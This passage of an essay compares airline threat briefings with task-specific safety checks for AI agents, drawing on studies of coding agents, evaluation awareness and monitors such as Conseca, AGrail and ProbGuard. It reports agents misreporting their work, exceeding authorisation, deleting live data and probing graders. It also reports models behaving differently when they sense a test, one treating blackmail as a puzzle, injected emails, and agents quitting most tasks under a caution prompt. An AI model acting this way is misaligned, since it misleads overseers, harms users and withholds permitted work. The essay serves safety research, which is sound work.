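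*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a cockpit audit of agents. The researchers used a language model to search 20,574 ordinary coding sessions, about a quarter of them from SWE-chat, for places where the developer objected to what the agent had done, and found 16,118. In 38% of these cases the agent had broken an explicit instruction, and in 23% it had misreported the state of its own work. In 11%, the cause was that the agent acted before it had learned enough about the project, which is the kind of error a briefing should reduce. An unclear instruction was a cause in 15%.

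About 90% of the episodes only wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust, and 8% did damage that was easy to reverse. Just 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. In most of these, an agent went beyond what the developer had authorised, for example by publishing a release without confirmation. The count of 11 is uncertain, because the model's severity ratings matched the human experts' only 64% of the time.

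The coding study also differs from a cockpit audit because it includes only errors that a developer noticed and objected to, while a cockpit observer also records errors that the crew never notices. The study would omit a file deletion that nobody has noticed yet. It would also omit any error that the agent corrected before anyone complained, so the finding that agents fixed only 3% of the visibly resolved problems unprompted is weak evidence of how often they catch their own mistakes.

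A fuller audit would take a random sample of ordinary transcripts and record the threats in each task, including any the agent didn't mention. It would also record what the agent did about each threat and how the task ended. *InfraBench* (2026) illustrates what reading an agent's actions can reveal. Its reviewers examined 16,511 commands from tests in which agents managed computer infrastructure. They flagged only 27, but these included the deletion of live data from a database the agent was supposed to repair. Most of the others were attempts to probe the grading system, which would have no direct equivalent in ordinary work.

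Auditors of agents have a better record than an observer with a notebook, because a transcript can contain every command and its result. They would still disagree about some cases. In the coding study, two researchers chose the same cause for only 65% of the episodes they both labelled, so Dekker's doubts about counting errors apply here too. Tang, Chen and colleagues suggest saving snapshots of the project, because the conversation did not show the cause in 27% of episodes.

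*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes that organisations also collect near misses, as aviation does. An audit could find many of these without waiting for user reports. It could also show which hazards an agent regularly leaves out of its briefings, and those would be good candidates for the fixed list.

Some of the safeguards for pilots would need an equivalent for AI agents. The transcripts contain private data from users and their companies, which would need protection even though an agent has no career to protect. The promise not to punish pilots may also have a counterpart, because a model that a developer trains to avoid whatever the auditors flag could learn to produce transcripts that look better without behaving better. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that future models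 may learn to obscure their intent in their written reasoning.

### Crews under observation and models in tests

Researchers worry that AI models may give their own "angel performance" in tests. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this an observer effect. A pilot knows that the person in the jump seat is an observer, but a model has to infer from the task whether it is being tested.

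Models can be very good at telling tests from real use. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked it which came from tests. In every group of traditional tests, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of transcripts from real use. It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. But the model was answering a direct question about a finished transcript, so the result doesn't show that it thinks about tests while it works.

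Researchers therefore also look for cases where a model mentions a test unprompted. GPT-5.2 did so in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples in the two groups of alignment tests, which check for behaviour the model's developers don't want, compared with 0.018% in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that the absence of such a mention proves little, because a model may recognise a test without saying so.

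A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) distinguishes recognition from action, and cites one study in which compliance differed by more than 1% in only five of 25 models. Other evidence shows that recognition can change behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes an experiment in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed passages about being tested, and less common when they inserted such passages. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves.

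Models may also behave worse when they recognise that a situation is artificial. Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* reports on Gemini in three artificial test environments. Gemini acted unethically less often when its reasoning described a trap or a safety test, but more often when it described a puzzle or a simulation without real consequences. In one scenario, it treated blackmailing an executive as the solution to a puzzle. The results don't establish that the belief caused the behaviour, but they show that a model can recognise an artificial situation and still behave badly.

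This makes tests of agents harder to interpret than cockpit audits, which probably err only by overrating the crew. A test could overrate or underrate an agent, depending on what the model infers the test is for.

Reading transcripts of real work avoids much of this problem, but it is possible only once the model is in use. To learn more before release, Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. For coding agents, another model imitated the results of commands, because an unreleased agent could damage a live system. When the imitating model had access to the original code and past results, a detector could no longer tell the simulated work from the real work.

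The method has missed some problems, however. Some models used a web browser as a calculator but acted as if they had performed a search. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the rate in real use was 35.2. They also note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. Developers therefore still need staged tests for rare and serious threats, even if the model may recognise the tests. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, similarly says that some high-stakes tasks may by their nature reveal that they are tests.

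If developers asked for threat briefings only in safety evaluations, an agent could take the request as a sign that it was being tested. It might then brief carefully and behave well in evaluations but do neither on real tasks. Asking for a briefing before real tasks as well would remove that clue and let an auditor compare the threats the agent named with what it then did.

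## What tests of AI agents show about task-specific risk checks

A threat briefing would help an AI agent only if the agent acts on the risks listed in the briefing, checks written for the task catch more than fixed rules do, and the extra caution doesn't block too much useful work. Researchers have tested these conditions separately, mostly on models from 2024 and 2025. Many of the tests use a monitor, a separate model or program that watches the agent, so they are weaker evidence about whether an agent can brief itself.

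### Knowing a risk and acting on it

Tang and colleagues gave nine models three tests built from the same 328 dangerous situations. These came from ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates the agent's tools. In one situation, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help freeing up space, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.

For the knowledge test, the researchers summarised the situation and the agent's action in general terms and asked the model whether the action was risky. For the identification test, they showed it the full record of the run and asked the same question. For the execution test, they cut the record off just before the risky step and let the model continue as the agent. The model passed only if another model scored its actions 3, the top safety score. They then repeated the execution test with general safety guidelines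 in the agent's prompt, and again with a checker that reviewed each action.

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | Execution with guidelines | Execution with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 99.4% | 60.4% | 18.6% | 49.1% | 70.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 98.5% | 77.1% | 25.6% | 50.0% | 72.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
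| Llama 3.1 70B (July 2024) | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |

Across all nine models, the average pass rate was about 99% for knowledge, 78% for identification and 13% for execution. Every situation was dangerous, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on knowledge and identification. The tests therefore don't measure how well the models tell dangerous actions from harmless ones. The 13% is lower than it would be on ordinary tasks, because the researchers chose situations in which some agent had already gone wrong.

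The improvements are better evidence that the models had knowledge they weren't using. Although the guidelines were the same for every task, they raised the average pass rate of the eight retested models from 14% to 45%. The checker raised it to 69%.

The checker is a separate call to the same model, so this part of the study tests a monitor. The checker reads the run so far and the proposed action, and looks for a risky step that the user hasn't confirmed. If it finds one, it sends criticism to the agent, which then proposes a different action. With GPT-4o-mini, one round of criticism gave most of the benefit.

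The checker did better when another call first rewrote the run as a general description. In a case about sharing financial data, the checker objected to the date range when it worked without this description. With it, the checker identified the real problem, that the agent was about to send sensitive information without the user's consent. An agent writing a briefing needs specific facts to find a threat, but it may recognise the threat's seriousness more easily after describing the situation in general terms.

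Tang and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.06) between a model's general ability and the gap between identifying a risk and avoiding it. They suggest that making models more capable may not close the gap. But the correlation is based on only nine models, too few to rule out a substantial trend in either direction.

Jia and colleagues, whose building-permit agent ignored its own finding, provide newer figures. They tested 12 agents, from GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, to 2026 models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each agent went through 2,144 short simulated tasks in which GPT-5.4 played a user who pressed it to go too far. The agents acted unsafely in 47.1% of the runs, and the rate for several agents exceeded 70%. The rate was also above 60% in tasks that gave agents misleading information, took many steps, or tested whether they drifted from the original goal. Every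 task contained a trap, so these figures don't show how often the agents would do harm in ordinary work.

In half the runs, the prompt included a statement that the agent was trusted to work independently. In the other half, it included a warning about the limits of the agent's authority and the risks of its actions. The warning reduced unsafe behaviour in most categories. A general warning takes almost no effort to add, so a task-specific check is worthwhile only if it works better. The checker did work better, with an improvement of 24 percentage points over the guidelines.

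### A policy for each task

The closest thing to a threat briefing in these experiments is Conseca, a system that writes a security policy before the agent starts work. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, describe how it operates:

1. A language model reads the user's request, the instructions for the agent's tools, a few example policies, and trusted background such as email addresses and file names.
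2. It writes a rule for each tool, covering whether the agent may use it, with what inputs, and why.
3. An ordinary program compares every command the agent proposes with these rules and blocks any that break them.
4. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and tries something else. It gives up after repeated failures.

For example, Alice asks her agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send mail only from her address, only to work addresses, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It forbids deleting any email, since the task doesn't require it.

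The model that writes the policy never reads the emails themselves, so an attacker can't change the policy by planting instructions in one. But the policy also can't account for anything the agent discovers later. If Alice asks the agent to do whatever her manager's email requests, the model has to choose which actions to allow or forbid without access to that request. In the log-deletion example, Conseca would have the file names but not the settings showing that the billing report needs some of those files.

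Tsai and Bagdasarian tested an agent built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, on 20 office tasks, five times each. It completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and 12.2 with a fixed policy that banned only deletion. It completed none with a fixed policy that banned every change to files or email, because all 20 tasks required changes.

The researchers also planted an email from an employee asking for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. The policy that banned only deletion did not block the forwarding. Conseca blocked it in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to carry out requests in urgent emails.

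This result shows that a task-specific policy can beat two crude fixed ones. A competent administrator would probably have written something in between, such as letting the agent send email but making it ask before forwarding anything about security. Tsai and Bagdasarian describe only this one planted message and call their results preliminary. Conseca's more reliable advantage is that a program enforces the policy, so the agent can't write a sensible rule and then ignore it.

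However, Conseca checks each command separately against its policy and has no rule for the total number of emails sent, even though sending 500 may be harmful when sending one is not. A threat briefing could include such a rule, such as stopping if the agent is about to send more than ten.

### Checks for each action

In *AGrail*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that writes new checks whenever an AI agent proposes an action. If the agent is about to move a file, for example, the monitor searches its memory for checks it has used on similar actions. One copy of a language model then revises these and adds others, guided by the general goals of keeping information accurate, private and available. It might add a check for whether the move would overwrite a file of the same name at the destination.

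A second copy of the model discards checks that are redundant, wrong or likely to block legitimate work. It runs the rest, either by reasoning or by using a tool to look in the folder. If a check fails, the monitor blocks the action. It then saves the useful checks for next time.

The researchers tested the monitor on agents built on GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o that carried out tasks on a real operating system. In some tasks, an attacker had planted instructions. In others, an action looked harmless but would do damage because of something in the environment, such as the existing file.

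| Monitor | Harmless actions allowed | Attacks that succeeded through planted instructions | Environmental dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGrail, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.6% | 0% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a plain prompt | 50.0% | 14.3% | 20% |
| GPT-4o with a plain prompt | 52.4% | 61.9% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Llama Guard 3, which sorts text into set categories of harm, is the closest to a fixed list. It was no use here, but its makers trained it to judge text, and a command to move a file contains nothing offensive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a plain prompt is a fairer comparison because AGrail used the same model. AGrail's generated checks allowed nearly all the harmless actions, while the plain prompt blocked half. Some of this gain may come from AGrail's memory and its tool for inspecting the computer. A monitor that can look in the folder can check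 whether a move would overwrite something, so it doesn't have to block the move just in case.

Generated checks added little when someone had already written down the rules. In a test about which hospital staff may see intensive-care records, AGrail was right in at most 98.4% of cases, compared with 98.7% for GuardAgent, an older monitor that depends on rules written in advance. On a set of web tasks with stated safety rules, plain GPT-4o with one worked example scored 99.0%, compared with 98.4% for AGrail at its best. This fits cockpit practice, where pilots use a fixed list for known hazards and the briefing for those particular to the flight.

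AGrail also turns some of its specific checks into something like a checklist. When Luo and colleagues gave it the same action repeatedly, the saved checks stopped changing much after about four rounds. This memory helped a weaker model most. Updating it during the web tasks raised accuracy from 67.9% to 84.1% with GPT-4o-mini, but only from 95.6% to 99.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Inexperienced pilots may benefit from a card of common threats for a similar reason.

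### Criteria for each instruction

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a study of training, gives a cleaner comparison between specific and fixed criteria, although it measures how well a model follows instructions, not how safely it acts. Each "checklist" in the study is written for a single instruction, so it is closer to a briefing than to a pilot's checklist.

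To make each list, small models wrote several answers of varying quality. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, used these to write weighted yes-or-no questions about the ways an answer could fail. For a request to translate a greeting, the questions were whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate and complete. The large model then scored pairs of new answers on each question, with help from small programs where they could check a point exactly. The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to prefer the answer with the higher weighted score.

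On InFoBench, a test of detailed instructions, training with the specific lists raised the share of requirements the model met from 78.1% to 84.1%. When the same large model instead judged answers on four fixed qualities, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, the share rose to 80.0%. On IFEval, which mainly tests format, the average score rose from 77.3% to 78.6% with the specific lists and fell to 74.6% with the fixed qualities.

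The specific lists still needed one fixed requirement, that the answer address the request directly and in a suitable tone. The researchers added it to every list because, in early trials, the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, which satisfied the questions without doing what the user wanted. An agent's briefing could have the same weakness if the agent treats satisfying its own checks as the goal.

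It also helped for the large model to look at failed answers before writing its lists. Training with lists it wrote from the instruction alone gave an average of 76.9% on IFEval, slightly worse than no training. An agent might also write a better briefing after reading records of how similar tasks went wrong.

These results don't carry over directly to safety. When the researchers used the lists to pick the better of two answers in a safety test, their picks matched the reference choice 71.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for a specialised scoring model. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* therefore warns against using the method as a substitute for safety training.

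### Rules that improve with use

Fixed rules can also be improved over time. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with rules written by experts and revises them using past runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The system applies the current rules to these runs and collects the mistakes. It then searches for a few facts that separate the dangerous runs the rules missed from the safe ones they flagged, and uses those facts to propose edits. It keeps the edit that improves the results most and repeats the process until no edit helps.

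In one example, a rule flags every program that contacts the network. This raises nine false alarms on programs that were only installing software, so the system adds an exception for software installers. It then finds that the rule missed a program that stole passwords by an indirect route, so it adds another rule that flags anything that both reads credentials and contacts an outside computer.

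Ma and colleagues tested this on 191 runs of agents executing code and 100 runs of a simulated household robot. GPT-5.1-Codex, a model from late 2025, produced the safe code runs and controlled the robot. The comparison included a language model that classified each run after seeing ten labelled examples.

| Task | Method | False alarms | Unsafe runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Experts' rules | 31 | 1 |
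| Code | Language model | 0 | 12 |
| Code | AutoSpec | 2 | 0 |
| Household | Experts' rules | 0 | 35 |
| Household | Language model | 9 | 4 |
| Household | AutoSpec | 4 | 3 |

The experts' rules were too broad for coding tasks and too narrow for household tasks, where they missed two-thirds of the unsafe runs. Revising the rules fixed most of both problems, but the size of the improvement is doubtful. Ma and colleagues say they tested the rules on runs kept out of the learning, but the household results cover all 52 unsafe runs in that dataset. They also generated the safe code runs to avoid the warning signs that the rules are built from, which probably made those runs easier to distinguish from the unsafe ones.

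A further, more informative test measured F1 scores on new tasks. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of unsafe runs caught, and a perfect detector scores 1. The revised rules scored 0.96 on new code tasks and 0.84 on new household tasks. The language model had scored 0.88 on the household runs in the main comparison, so the revised rules may be no more accurate than the model on household tasks.

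Ten practitioners found AutoSpec's rules much easier to correct than the language model's decisions, and the rules need no model calls while the agent works. But they can use only facts that someone has already taught the system to recognise. AutoSpec could learn that deleting files under legal hold is unsafe only if one of those facts recorded whether a file was on hold. It therefore most resembles an airline revising its checklists after an audit.

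### Predicting trouble from earlier runs

Rules of this kind usually react to an action that is already dangerous. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) tries to warn earlier by learning how an agent's runs usually unfold. An expert first defines the unsafe condition, such as leaving the kitchen for too long with the stove on. The system then reduces each moment of a run to a few yes-or-no facts, in this example whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is a state.

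From 30 recorded runs of a task, the system estimates how likely the agent is to move from one state to another. If the agent was in state *i* a total of *nᵢ* times and moved from there to state *j* on *nᵢⱼ* of them, the estimate is

(*nᵢⱼ* + 1) / (*nᵢ* + *kᵢ*),

where *kᵢ* is the number of states that can follow *i*. Suppose the agent was in the kitchen with the stove on 40 times, left 6 times, and had three possible next states. The estimated chance of leaving is 7/43, or about 16%. Adding 1 keeps the system from treating a move as impossible just because it hasn't happened yet.

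The system combines these estimates into the probability that the run will stay safe from its current state. If that probability is below a chosen threshold, the system either stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The warning identifies the rule at risk, the current state and the move that would probably lead to trouble. It describes a specific threat and includes evidence for it, but a separate program finds the threat, and the agent still has to choose the countermeasure.

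The method can predict only the unsafe conditions that the expert defined, and it needs earlier runs of the same task. Thirty runs are too few for the statistical guarantee that Wang and colleagues derive, which would need at least 530 runs for the household tasks.

### What stopping costs

ProbGuard's household experiment gives the clearest figures on how much caution reduces task completion. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and without a monitor it completed 59.4% of its tasks and behaved unsafely in 40.6%. The last column shows how many fewer tasks the agent completed for each unsafe run the monitor prevented.

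| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed | Completed tasks lost per unsafe run prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% | – |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 0.9 |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 0.9 |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 1.1 |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 1.3 |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 0.4 |

Stopping runs at random would have lost about 1.5 completed tasks for each unsafe run prevented, so the strictest setting was only slightly better than chance. Because the agent behaved unsafely in 41% of its runs, many tasks probably began with less than a 90% chance of staying safe, and the monitor stopped them before anything had gone wrong. Warnings lost far fewer completed tasks because the agent could change its plan and still finish. This supports the requirement for a countermeasure in threat briefings, since an agent that only notices a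 threat can do little except stop or carry on.

False alarms also limit how early a warning can come. Wang and colleagues tried the same method on Apollo, a driving system that doesn't use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives, but in one collision scenario the warning came only 0.34 seconds before the crash. At 0.7, the warning came almost 24 seconds before, but the monitor also flagged every safe drive.

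### Letting the agent quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested the agent's own judgment instead of a monitor's. They gave 12 models the 144 ToolEmu tasks under three prompts. The first was the ordinary prompt, the second added that the agent could quit at any time, and the third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. In one task, a user asks the agent to give Alice Smith access for a delivery, but the details are ambiguous, so an agent that goes ahead could let in the wrong person.

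Another model, Qwen3-32B, rated safety and helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 3. These are the results for five of the models under the ordinary prompt and the prompt that required quitting.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
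| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |

Averaged over all 12 models, safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Permission to quit, without the instruction about when to quit, raised safety by 0.17. The full gain therefore depended on giving agents a reason to look for danger as well as permission to quit. The instruction was the same for every task, but it made the agent judge the particular task, much as a pilot does when the other pilot asks what the threats are.

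The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because some models hardly ever quit, and some of those scored slightly higher. The six proprietary models lost about 0.10 on average, and GPT-4o lost more than a quarter of its score. Most scores were also low to begin with. Bonagiri and colleagues reasonably conclude that the agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway.

But all 144 tasks were risky and lacked information the agent needed, so the study can't show how often an agent would abandon routine work. Read literally, the instruction would make an agent quit almost any task, because it can rarely rule out every bad consequence. An agent that quit 72% of ordinary tasks would be useless, however safe it was. Tests of caution need harmless tasks as well, like those Luo and colleagues included.

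Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4o on both measures, and quitting improved its safety less. This is some evidence that greater capability reduces the problem, though it comes from one model. If later models are also safer by default, older results will overstate how much a briefing can help.

### A comparison at equal cost

None of these experiments compares a threat briefing with a fixed checklist that takes the same amount of work. The methods differ greatly in how much extra work they require and who does it.

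| Method | Who does the checking | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Checker from the risk-knowledge study | A separate call to the agent's model | At least one model call per action |
| Conseca | A separate model writes the policy and a program enforces it | One model call per task, which can take seconds |
| AGrail | Two copies of a separate model | At least two model calls per action |
| AutoSpec | A program | Labelled runs beforehand, then no model calls |
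| ProbGuard | A program | 30 runs of each task beforehand, then under 50 milliseconds per step |
| Instruction to quit | The agent | A few sentences in the prompt |

The amount of text each check uses matters to the comparison, because extra thinking might help regardless of its subject. If a long briefing beats a three-line checklist, the benefit could come from its length. A monitor can also offset some of the text it adds. ProbGuard used 12% less text than AgentSpec, a monitor with fixed rules, because it ended bad runs sooner.

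A fair test would give the same agent the same tasks and the same limits on text and tool use under four conditions: a general warning, a fixed checklist, a briefing, and a short checklist followed by a briefing. An experienced administrator who hadn't seen the tasks would write the checklist, so that it was neither unreasonably strict nor tailored to the test. Some tasks would be harmless, some would contain hazards on the checklist, and some would contain hazards found only in that task. The researchers would count unsafe actions, completed tasks and needless stops, and report them separately for each kind of task, because a different mix could change which method does best.

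This would be much easier to run than a trial with airline crews, because pilots who fly the same simulated arrival twice will remember where the trouble was. Researchers can reset a simulated server and give the agent the same job under every condition, without the agent remembering the previous attempt.
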